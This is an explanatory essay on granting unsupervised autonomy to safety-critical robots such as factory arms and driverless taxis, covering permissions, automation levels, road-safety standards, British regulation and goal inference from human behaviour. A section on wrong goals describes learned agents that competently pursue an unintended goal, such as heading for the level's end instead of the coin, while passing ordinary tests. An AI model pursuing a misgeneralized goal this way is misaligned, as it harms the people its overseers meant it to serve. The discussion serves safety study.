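# How much unsupervised autonomy to grant safety-critical robots, and on what evidence

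## What it means to let a robot work unsupervised

A safety-critical robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses its own movements and can injure somebody if it chooses badly or breaks down. Examples include driverless cars and factory arms that share a floor with workers. Such a robot can work with a person watching every move, with a person on call who steps in when it signals for help, or alone. Reducing supervision saves labour and lets robots work in more places, but it also makes it less likely that a person will catch a mistake. Whoever runs or regulates the robot has to decide how much supervision to remove, and on what evidence.

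### The terms of the decision

A robot's principal is the person or organisation whose goals it should serve. A robot may have several principals. A factory arm serves both the worker beside it and the company that owns it, and the company may want a faster line while the worker wants more space. A robot can also hurt people who are not its principals. For example, a cyclist bears some of the risk of a driverless taxi's trip without having any say in where it goes.

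Supervision means a person's duty to watch the robot and step in, though research on human-machine systems uses the word more broadly. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides a supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring the automation, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. A company that sends out unsupervised robots still plans their work, programs them, and studies what went wrong afterwards, but nobody watches and intervenes while the robots move.

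A robot works unsupervised when its safety does not depend on anyone watching it and stepping in. The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has a similar definition, in a section that did not take effect when the Act passed. It says a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. This test is slightly different because it asks whether somebody is watching, not whether safety requires it. An engineer may watch a trial of a vehicle that would be just as safe without her, while a tired attendant may stop watching a robot that is not safe without him. For cars, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) specifies that a driver who neglects to monitor the road still has the driver's role. By the same reasoning,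 the attendant's robot is still supervised, though badly, and its hours without incident should not count as proof that it can work alone.

A robot that can call a person for help is harder to classify. The 2018 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* distinguishes monitoring from merely being receptive to an alert, using the example of a person who notices a fire alarm without having monitored it. European law has a similar arrangement for mobile machines. CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary from the trade association for farm machinery makers, describes a supervisor who receives information and alerts from an autonomous machine and can stop or restart it. Such a machine is supervised if it needs the supervisor's answer to avoid hurting someone, however rarely it calls. If it brings itself to a safe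 state before calling, it counts as unsupervised, and the person who answers is restoring service. Driverless fleets employ many people in this role. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a copy of the 2021 text that SAE issued jointly with the standards body ISO, lists remote assistance among the ordinary functions of running a driverless fleet, along with dispatching and repair.

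A permission specifies what a robot may do, where, under what supervision and for how long. An example is "The arm may carry parts along one aisle on the day shift, with a supervisor on call, for three months." Simply calling the arm autonomous is not a permission, because it leaves these terms unspecified.

A permission's operational domain is the set of places and conditions in which it applies. Vehicle engineers use a near-identical term, operational design domain, for the conditions under which a feature is designed to function. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle operating only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. The manufacturer chooses the design domain, and whoever grants the permission may allow only part of it. The British Act ties its test of self-driving to the location and circumstances of the journey, so the same car could pass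 on one road and fail on another.

Fallback is what the robot or a person does to reach a safe state when the robot cannot go on, because something has broken or because it is about to leave its domain. Fallback is a separate ability from doing the job, so a system may drive well through a traffic jam and still be unable to get itself off the road when a sensor fails. The safe state also depends on the setting. In one example from the joint text carried by iTeh Standards, a driverless vehicle in a city centre suffers a failure, switches on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help. In another, a vehicle travelling at speed on a freeway has to leave the active lanes before it stops. For a factory arm, stopping in place is usually enough, unless someone's hand is caught under it.

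### Degrees of automation

The idea that autonomy comes in degrees predates most of the robots it is now applied to. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, their study of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system either was automated or was not.

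At level 1 the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer sets out the options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the person may or may not perform. From level 5 upwards the computer can act itself, though at level 5 it needs the person's approval, and at level 6 it must tell the person its choice in time for them to stop it. At levels 7 to 9 the computer does the whole job. It reports to the person afterwards every time at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when it judges that the person should be told at level 9. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job.

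The step from level 5 to level 6 matters more for safety than its size on the scale suggests. If the person doesn't respond, perhaps because they have fallen asleep, a level 5 robot waits, but a level 6 robot goes ahead.

Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to choose, though O'Reilly notes that the 1978 report was never meant to provide it. A single number also combines functions that a designer can automate separately. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate all four to different degrees. A robot arm might locate parts and people without help, estimate by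 itself what a worker wants next, wait for approval before choosing an unfamiliar part, and then deliver it on its own. Averaging those into "level 6" would hide which decisions still involve a person, and a safety engineer needs to know that most.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge a proposed degree of automation mainly by its effects on human performance, with reliability and the severity of bad outcomes as secondary criteria, because automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. For example, a worker who no longer fetches parts now has to keep track of a moving arm. This ordering suits a control room, but when a robot works alone there is little operator performance left to protect, so the decision has to rest mainly on the secondary criteria.

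For road vehicles, the usual scale is SAE's, which sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 to 5, by who does which part of the driving. The 2021 edition keeps these levels, which the 2018 edition laid out as follows.

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
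| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At level 2 the driver must watch the road. At level 3 the driver can stop watching but must respond to a request to take over, and at level 4 even that duty ends. A level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it issues the request, but its safety still depends on a person taking over. A car is therefore unsupervised, in the sense that matters here, only from level 4. The level alone is not enough to justify letting a car drive unsupervised, because it describes how the work is divided between driver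 and machine and leaves out, among other things, how well the machine drives.

### Wrong goals and poor performance

An unsupervised robot can do harm by competently pursuing the wrong goal or by pursuing the right one badly. The two failures may cause the same injury, but detecting them beforehand requires quite different tests.

The standard example of a wrong goal comes from a video game. Researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score, to train software agents to run through obstacle courses and collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the course. When the researchers moved it to random positions, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully but, as *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts, they ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021),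 which presented the first experimental demonstrations of this kind of failure, explains that the agents' capability generalised but their goal did not.

Nothing in the agents' record could have exposed the fault, because "get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned the same score on every training course. A million more courses of the same design would only have confirmed that the agents were good at running. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines this failure as one in which the system, in a new situation, has every capability it needs for the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. Since a system that fails in this way is competent by definition, proof of competence can hardly count as evidence against the failure.

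More competence may even make things worse. Suppose a robot plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring them, but the scoring is biased. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that better predictions could then make the robot fail more badly, because it would plan more effectively towards the wrong goal.

The 2018 edition of the SAE taxonomy gives an example of poor performance. A car is driving itself at level 3 when one of its radar sensors fails, and it can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. It prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over and slows down in the meantime. Its goal, to get the passengers to their destination without hitting anything, is correct throughout. Even a thorough audit of that goal would have revealed nothing about the radar. Deliberately disabling a radar on a test track would show how the car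 responds, but the same kind of test on the game agents would have revealed nothing about the coin.

The distinction is less clear in practice than in these two examples. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) observes that outside the laboratory a wrong goal may often produce clumsy behaviour too, and that researchers could not yet show conclusively that the known cases involve a learned goal rather than some other failure to generalise. It adds that systems with badly wrong goals are unlikely to be deployed if their capabilities have visibly failed as well. That is some comfort, but if ordinary testing weeds out the clumsy systems, the robots that reach the factory floor or the street with wrong goals will mostly be ones that look competent. Agents in simple games show that this failure is possible, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it happens in industrial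 machines.

### Two running cases

One invented case is a factory robot arm on a wheeled base that fetches parts from storage and brings them to workers at assembly benches. It estimates what each worker wants by watching what they reach for, where they put things down and how close they let it come, rather than having their preferences programmed in. A worker currently watches the robot at all times, and the factory would like to stop paying for that supervision.

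A robot can fail in familiar ways, such as when its gripper slips, but it can also learn the wrong goal, which is harder to see. In another of the games that *Institutional AI* describes, agents learned to open chests with keys in a world with twice as many chests as keys. When the ratio was reversed, they still collected every key, although only half were useful. An arm that studied its workers during a rush could likewise learn that they always want more parts, and keep delivering them, gently and on time, to a bench where somebody needs room to move. Or it might notice that workers lean towards it at each handover and conclude that they like it close, when they lean only because it stops too far away.

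The other case is a driverless taxi service. Its cars operate at level 4 on city streets, with no one in the driver's seat and remote staff who help a car after it has stopped. The company now wants to use freeways. Its city record is some evidence of how the cars would perform there, since they would carry the same sensors and much of the same software. But speeds are higher on a freeway, and a car in trouble there has to cross moving traffic to reach safety.

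The taxi poses a goal problem as well as a performance problem, though much of the evidence about it will concern performance. On a slow street, stopping is a good response to almost any doubt, so a system that learned there could come to treat stopping and being safe as the same thing, much as the game agents treated the end of the course and the coin. On a freeway, it might then brake smoothly to a stop in a lane of moving traffic.

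The decision about either robot starts with stating what the robot may do unsupervised and how safe it must be. The next step is to consider how a robot infers what people want from what they do, and how to check the assumption about human rationality behind that inference. Then come the rules for when the robot should act, ask or stop, and the physical limits that protect people when it has misread them. The steps after that are to work out how much evidence is enough, make the safety case and grant the permit. The permission can later widen, narrow or lapse, as the freeway restrictions of 2026 illustrate. The last step is to judge how much autonomy the evidence supports.

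## Stating the permission and how safe the robot must be

A permission is precise enough when two people who read the same log would agree on whether the robot had kept to it. Suppose a factory manager writes that an arm "may work autonomously in the assembly hall." If the arm then bumps a worker's shoulder at walking pace, the manager and the safety engineer could disagree about whether the permission allowed it. A precise permission needs several separate entries. Deciding how safe the robot must be while it keeps to them comes next and is harder.

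### The fields of a permission

The entry for the task should describe the result people want as well as the movements. An arm permitted to "carry parts to the benches" could keep piling parts onto a bench where somebody needs room. Changing the entry to "bring the next part the worker needs and leave the work surface clear" would rule that out, and it suggests testing the arm beside a worker who already has enough parts. The entry should also set the limits of the job. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, a governance proposal from the company Wybe Labs, imagine a care-home resident who asks a robot for insulin. The robot may be able to fetch it, but it should decline, alert the nursing staff and record the request, because giving medicine is outside its permission.

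The operational domain needs measurable conditions that can be logged, such as "visibility above 200 metres and no standing water", rather than terms like "good weather" that people can dispute. The robot must also be able to detect that it is about to leave the domain, or it cannot be relied on to stay inside.

Capping a robot's speed and force limits how badly a mistake can hurt someone. The energy of a moving body grows with the square of its speed, so a taxi at 65 miles an hour carries nearly seven times as much as it does at 25. Changing just one of these limits can turn a modest permission into a very large one. The entry for contact covers whether the robot may touch people and for what purpose, since handing someone a part and helping someone out of a chair carry different risks even at the same speed. For a car, this entry mostly covers clearance, such as how much room to leave a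 motorcyclist.

Where safety relies on a person, the entry for supervision should give that person's role, the number of robots they supervise and how fast they must respond. British law bases its main distinction between self-driving vehicles on this reliance. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* explains that the law separates vehicles that can drive a whole journey with no "user in charge" from those that may need somebody to take control for part of it.

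A fallback rule must specify both a safe state and a deadline for reaching it. An arm moving at 0.8 metres a second that takes half a second to stop can travel up to 40 centimetres first, so it could hit a person standing 30 centimetres away. A rule that it must stop "immediately" doesn't specify how long it may take. Stopping is also not always safe. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that turned across a multi-lane road at night on the assumption that a speeding oncoming car would turn off. When the other car kept going straight, the robotaxi made an emergency stop in that car's path, and several people were injured.

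The permission should state the software version, because evidence about one version may not hold for the next. Koopman warns in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that every change of equipment, software or operating area can weaken predictions from past data. The permission should also expire on a set date or after a set number of operating hours, so that somebody reviews the evidence again even if nothing has gone wrong.

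The label "level 4" fills in almost none of these entries. A shuttle that circles a campus at 15 miles an hour and a taxi on a freeway at night can both be level 4.

### A worked scheme

ARC, short for Autonomous Robotics Compliance, turns many of these entries into codes. Eide and Holt published it on 9 September 2026, mainly for care homes, hospitals and warehouses. It has three layers. Testers first check whether the AI model inside the robot stays within physical safety limits. Independent reviewers then assess the complete robot, and finally the site operator and a named responsible person authorise it to work. That authorisation covers one robot, one class of task and one site, so the same robot can have broader permission in a warehouse than in a care home.

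Each grant has an autonomy grade. The grades are remote control by a person (A0), assisted execution (A1), supervised task autonomy (A2), conditional autonomy (A3), limited high autonomy (A4) and open autonomy (A5). Two other entries in the grant limit how high the grade can be.

| Entry | Class | Highest autonomy grade |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with people | C0: none | No cap of its own |
| | C1: working near people and interacting with them | No cap of its own |
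| | C2: physical assistance | A2, with live supervision |
| | C3: clinical actions on the body | A1 |
| Learning | LM0: frozen software | A4 |
| | LM1: updates only through approved releases | A4 |
| | LM2: learning on site | A3 |
| | LM3: learning across a fleet | A2, unless each site controls its updates |

Eide and Holt provide no route to approval for A5, the permission for a robot to work with neither supervision nor limits, because they think the available evidence cannot support it. A more general reason to agree is that evidence always comes from particular conditions, so it can hardly justify a permission without conditions.

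The scheme also ranks environments, from controlled industrial sites (E0) through certified institutions (E1) to private homes (E2). Evidence from a lower class does not count towards a higher one, so a thousand hours without incident in a care home would not help a robot qualify to work in a private kitchen. When something goes wrong, the robot must secure whatever it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait, in that order. This order suits a robot carrying soup but suits the factory arm less well, because securing a part is the wrong first step if a worker's fingers are caught between it and the gripper.

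In Eide and Holt's worked example, a robot delivers meals in a care home. Its made-up test scores average 857, but its score of 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations is below the floor of 750, so it receives only a conditional result and starts at A2. To reach A3, it needs at least 400 supervised hours at the site, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, correct use of the fallback ladder in at least 98% of cases, and no unresolved injury or near miss. The intervention limit allows only one intervention in 400 hours. If interventions come at random, a robot with twice the permitted rate would still meet that limit about four times in ten.

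The proposal rests on very little test data, all of it from ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark of how well AI models understand physical danger. Every leading model in that study, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke safety constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to reason about a particular robot body, physics and images together. Newer models have since replaced all three. Eide and Holt would require a rate below 15% before a robot could start even provisional work near care-home residents, so none of the leading models tested would have qualified if the ASIMOV-2.0 results carried over to that setting.

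These figures are a good reason to test the model, but they cannot show that the rest of the scheme prevents injuries. Eide and Holt call their thresholds informed proposals that should be revised using deployment data. They base the caps on physical contact and the rule against transferring evidence on a 2022 study by Saplacan and Tørresen of how older people perceive social robots, which is better evidence about acceptance than about injury.

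The factory arm updates its estimate of what each worker wants from shift to shift, so it would probably count as learning on site. The learning caps would then keep it from ever rising above A3, even if it only ever adjusted how far away to stop. A finer rule would freeze the estimation method and limit what the estimates may change. The new UN framework for cars is blunter. It does not let an automated driving system rely on software that modifies itself in real time, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

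The rule against transfer is hard to apply to the taxi because roads can't be neatly ranked from easy to demanding. A freeway has higher speeds and fewer places to stop than a city street, but it has no crossings and few pedestrians. A sensible permission would count the taxi's city record as evidence of abilities needed on both kinds of road, such as tracking other vehicles, and require new evidence for merging and reaching the shoulder.

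### How safe is safe enough on the road

A robot can follow every term of its permission and still hurt people too often, so someone also has to set a minimum level of safety. For cars, the obvious minimum is the safety of the average human driver, whom the machine is replacing.

How safe the average human driver is depends on which drivers, conditions, roads and countries are counted. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, point out that it is unfair to compare a new robotaxi on empty city streets in fair weather with drivers at large, whose cars are about twelve years old on average and some of whom are driving drunk, at dusk or in snow. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous class of road is about five times that on the Turnpike, the safest. A robotaxi could therefore have a death rate well below the statewide average and still be more dangerous than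 the human drivers it joins on the freeway. Rates also differ between countries. Koopman and Widen give one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom.

Many people are also unimpressed by a car that is safer than the average driver. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) explains this by citing a 2019 study by Nees in which most respondents rated their own driving as above average, so such a car does not sound to them like an improvement. Koopman and Widen cite a survey by Liu and colleagues (2018) which suggests that people might tolerate a machine four to five times as safe as a human driver, but would broadly accept one only if it were a hundred times as safe.

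A stricter standard is the competent and careful driver, which excludes drunk and distracted drivers. A UN forum adopted a regulation in June 2026 that uses this standard, and UN News (2026) reports that its supporters include China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. But no one keeps crash statistics for competent and careful drivers as a group. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a British proposal that manufacturers explain how they apply the standard, either by comparing the car with a model of a reference driver or by checking for particular behaviours. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering using as its reference a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

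A positive balance of risk, by contrast, concerns outcomes. The German government's Ethics Commission held in 2017 that licensing automated driving is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving. A car can meet one of these standards and fail the other. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis whose unexpected braking gets them rear-ended twice as often as human-driven cars. The driver behind is legally at fault every time, but the extra crashes still count against the balance of risk.

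*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes several safety benchmarks in ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in a car has broken. Besides checking for a positive balance of risk, a manufacturer can compare the car's performance with that of similar established systems, or ask whether the risk can feasibly be reduced further.

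Regulators in the United States and the European Union mostly ask for the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman argues that in practice they enforce this through recalls, which address specific defects such as an airbag that fails to inflate. A car that crashes more than others for no identifiable reason can stay on sale. He suggests that if every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old, the roads could be much more dangerous than they are now, but there might be no defect to justify a recall.

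### What a good average can hide

Koopman's main objection to relying on the balance of risk is that total harm can fall while becoming concentrated. He imagines that all American cars become driverless overnight and annual road deaths drop from about 40,000 to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Hardly anyone would call that result acceptable, despite the fall in deaths.

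He does not expect this to happen. The example shows only that total deaths cannot be the whole standard. In a milder version, the risk to pedestrians triples while robotaxi passengers become perfectly safe. Total deaths could still fall substantially, but people who never ride in the cars would face more risk while those who do became safer. A fleet's average can also make the computer driver look safer than it is. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet that is safer than human drivers only because its cars have automatic emergency braking, while switching on the computer driver makes the same cars less safe. They cite an analysis by Goodall (2023) in which early users of one automated feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off.

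Koopman would therefore replace the single number with a set of constraints. A vehicle must meet all of them, and exceeding one cannot make up for failing another. The constraints include a positive risk balance, no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users, no unresolved safety defect and no unjustified breaking of traffic rules.

The reply is that waiting kills people too. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* presents 2017 modelling by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly better than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, compared with waiting until they are nearly perfect. The argument is stronger now that one company, Waymo, has a substantial record. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, though sceptical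 of the larger promises, reports the company's figure that its cars are 92% less likely than average human drivers in the same places to be in a crash with serious injuries or deaths. Zipper (2026), a critic writing for Bloomberg, says enthusiasts conclude that regulations holding such cars back are in effect killing people.

Koopman accepts that the cars need not be perfect, and that there is no reason to hold back a vehicle that meets every constraint. The remaining dispute is about a car that lowers total harm but fails a constraint. Kalra and Groves's result has limited force there, because it concerns waiting for near perfection, perhaps for decades, whereas a fleet owner might repair a known fault in months. The permission can often reduce the harm from waiting, too, by limiting where and when the car drives. If a car is dangerous around school crossings, its operator can keep it away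 from them at the start and end of the school day and let it drive everywhere else. Such limits do not help when the weakness matters wherever the car drives, for example if it does not reliably recognise people in wheelchairs. That car should wait for the repair, because releasing it sooner would expose people who gain nothing from the service to a new, known risk.

### The British choice

In 2022 the United Kingdom's Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, reported on three possible safety standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but opinions otherwise split. The Automated Vehicles Act then required safety principles that aim for automated vehicles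 to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and for roads to be safer than they would otherwise be.

The draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on 17 June, sets the standard at the lower end of that range, equivalent to a careful and competent driver. The department's two main reasons for going no higher are that nobody has defined a measurable standard above it, and that demanding more than the UN regulation would slow approvals and so delay the expected safety benefits. The second reason is a version of the argument about the harm of waiting. The department adds that careful and competent is already a higher standard than that of the average driver.

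It also declined to set a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions. British fleets are too small to show whether they have met one, police forces record crashes inconsistently, and collision figures arrive only after the decision to authorise. Instead, it set out ten principles covering matters such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and staying within the vehicle's limits. One principle is that any comparison with human drivers should use similar places and circumstances, and drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

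The department was clearly aware of the objection to averages. A companion document with the same main title, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), summarises 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. Many respondents wanted every group of road users to become safer, and 85% of those who answered the question supported a principle of equality and fairness. The draft's sixth principle is accordingly that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This wording allows some increase, and the draft gives no figure for how much. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, also find the seventh principle too weak, because being "considerate around" vulnerable people seems less demanding than the careful and competent standard.

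The consultation closed on 9 September, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. In October techUK, the technology industry's trade body, backed both the standard and the lack of numerical targets. The final text still needs Parliament's approval, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*.

The weakest step in the draft is the department's inference that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the fleet as a whole will be as safe as they are. Examiners can only look for behaviour they have thought of, and a fleet shares its software, so one overlooked fault appears in every car at once, which does not happen with human drivers. The Act's separate duty to monitor the fleet each year is therefore an essential part of the standard.

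### The factory method

In factories, engineers instead list the ways a machine could hurt someone and reduce each risk in turn, first by changing the design and then by adding safeguards. The standard ISO 13849-1, which covers safety functions such as a protective stop, belongs to the second stage, according to DGUV, the German accident insurers' association. NewTec, an engineering firm, explains that a greater hazard requires a safety function with a higher performance level. Engineers usually judge the hazard by how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could get out of the way.

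Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives the range of dangerous failures per hour for each of the five levels, and the last column here converts these ranges into hours between failures.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to about 330,000 hours |
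| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | About 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |

A company that runs 100 arms for 5,000 hours a year each should expect one dangerous failure of a protective stop every two years if the stops only just meet level d, and one every twenty years if they only just meet level e. A dangerous failure means the stop would not work if someone needed it, so an injury follows only if someone needs it before anybody notices the fault.

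Because each hazard has its own target, a very safe gripper cannot make up for an unreliable stop. Koopman wants much the same rule for cars. But the method does not cover hazards that nobody listed, and many small risks can still add up to a large one. The most important gap is that the numbers measure only how reliably a safety function works once triggered, so even a level e stop does not help if the arm's software does not trigger it.

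### Two permissions filled in

Both running cases can now have a draft. The figures are illustrative, and the evidence may turn out not to support them.

| Entry | Factory arm | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and version | One named arm and software release; only its estimates of workers' wishes may change, within set bounds | Listed cars on one software release; no learning on the road |
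| Task | Bring the next part the worker needs and leave the work surface clear | Carry passengers between listed freeway entrances and exits |
| Operational domain | One aisle and six benches; day shift; dry floor | Listed sections with a usable shoulder or exit at least every half mile; dry road or light rain; no roadworks |
| Speed and force | 0.8 m/s in the aisle, 0.25 m/s within a metre of anyone; pushes no harder than 60 newtons | Posted limit, up to 65 mph; lower in rain |
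| Contact with people | Handing over parts only | None; set clearances for motorcyclists and people on the shoulder |
| Supervision | None while it moves; the shift leader restarts it after a stop | None while it drives; remote staff help once it has reached a safe state |
| Fallback | Stop within half a second; free anyone who is caught; wait | Leave the active lanes within 30 seconds; stop in a lane only if the car cannot go on |
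| Safety bar | Every listed hazard reduced; protective stop at level d or better; no worker at greater risk than under supervision | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers on the same roads; no group at materially greater risk; no unresolved defect |
| Expiry | Three months or any new release | Six months or any new release |

The entries depend on one another. At 65 miles an hour the taxi covers a little over half a mile in 30 seconds, so its domain requires a shoulder or an exit at least that often. If the company wanted to add a stretch with a two-mile bridge and no shoulder, it would have to show that a damaged car could drive that far safely, or keep the car off the bridge. The required level of safety also depends on the road. Freeways are among the safest roads per mile for human drivers, so a taxi that compares well with people in the city may have a smaller lead on freeways,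 or none.

Each draft uses an idea from the other industry. The taxi needs factory-style reliability targets for the parts that get it to the side of the road. The robot arm needs a check on who bears the risk, because a clearance distance that suits most workers may be too short for someone who moves slowly or uses a wheelchair.

An inspector with a stopwatch and a force gauge could check most of the arm's column in an afternoon, but not the task. "The next part the worker needs" depends on what the worker has in mind, which the arm has to estimate from what the worker does, and no performance level applies to that estimate.

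## Inferring what people want from what they do

Researchers represent what a worker wants as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions. Goal inference means estimating that function from what she does. Alternatively, a programmer can write the reward function by hand, which requires putting a number on everything that matters. *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject in The Gradient, gives the example of deciding exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs.

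### The steps and the choice rule

The designer first lists candidate reward functions, one for each thing the person might want, and gives each a starting probability, or prior. The designer also supplies a model of how a person with each reward function would act. The robot then observes an action and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate's prior by the probability of the action under that candidate and rescaling the results to add up to one. This shifts probability toward the candidates under which the action was more likely.

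The usual model of the person is a choice rule:

P(action | goal) is proportional to exp(β × reward)

The reward is the action's score under the goal, and β is the rationality parameter, which measures how reliably the person picks the higher-scoring action. If β is zero, the person chooses at random. If β is 1, an action that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and one that scores two points more is about 7.4 times as likely. When β is large, the person almost always takes the best action available.

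*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives this rule by assuming we know only that a person's choices score, on average, within some margin of the best she could have made. Many patterns of choice fit this assumption, and the exponential rule is the one that assumes nothing further. A wider margin corresponds to a smaller β.

The rule always multiplies β by the reward, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. A careful person with mild preferences therefore looks just like a careless person with strong ones, and the designer has to fix either β or the rewards before estimating the other.

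### A worker sends a cart

Suppose a worker can send carts of parts by a short route that passes close to a press or a long one that keeps clear of it. The designer lists two reward functions.

| What the worker values | Score of the short route | Score of the long route |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 1 |
| Clearance from the press | 1 | 3 |

With β = 1, a worker who values clearance takes the long route with probability e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 0.88, and a worker who values speed takes it with probability 0.12. If the two candidates start equally likely, one long-route choice raises the probability of clearance to 0.88. Each further long-route choice multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, so the probability reaches 0.98 after two choices and 0.998 after three. A short-route choice divides the odds by the same factor, which cancels one long-route choice.

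The prior matters most when the designer has seen few choices. If the designer knew that nine in ten workers in the factory valued speed, one long-route choice would raise the probability that a worker values clearance only from 0.10 to 0.45, but three would raise it to 0.98.

This calculation counts each trip as an independent decision. If the worker took the long route three times because a supervisor had told her to that morning, the three trips would provide no more information than one.

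### From watching a person to sharing a goal

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for this problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. Ng and Russell started from behaviour they assumed was optimal and looked for the reward function behind it. They found that many reward functions usually make the same behaviour optimal. Even a function that scores everything at zero fits, because it makes every action equally good. To choose one, they preferred functions that made the observed behaviour beat its alternatives by a wide margin and, as The Gradient explains, that rewarded only a few situations. These preferences are sensible, but they add no information about the person.

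Ramachandran and Amir (*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2007) kept the whole set of reward functions and gave each a probability. They also dropped the assumption that the person never makes a mistake, using a confidence parameter that has the same role as β. They proved that a robot acting on these probabilities loses least on average if it plans for the probability-weighted average of the candidate reward functions. After the worker chooses the long route once, the averaged scores are 2.76 for the long route and 1.24 for the short one, so the arm would send its own carts the long way.

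*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied the choice rule to whole routes rather than to each turning. The results differ when routes branch unevenly. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them begin with the same turning. Applying the rule at each turning gives those two routes a probability of 25% each and the other route 50%. Applying it to whole routes gives each a probability of one third, which makes more sense if the driver has no reason to prefer any of them.

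"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" reports a test of its method on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The method used their routes to estimate how much they disliked different types of road and turn. On held-out trips, its predicted routes matched an average of 79% of the distance, against 72% for a model that assumed drivers took the fastest route. The drivers evidently considered more than time, though the improvement is modest.

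Passively watching people has limits, however good the statistics are. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot that adopted a person's reward function would learn to want coffee for itself in the morning, when it should aim to satisfy the person's wishes. They also noted that efficient behaviour can be poor teaching. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot has been left on the heat.

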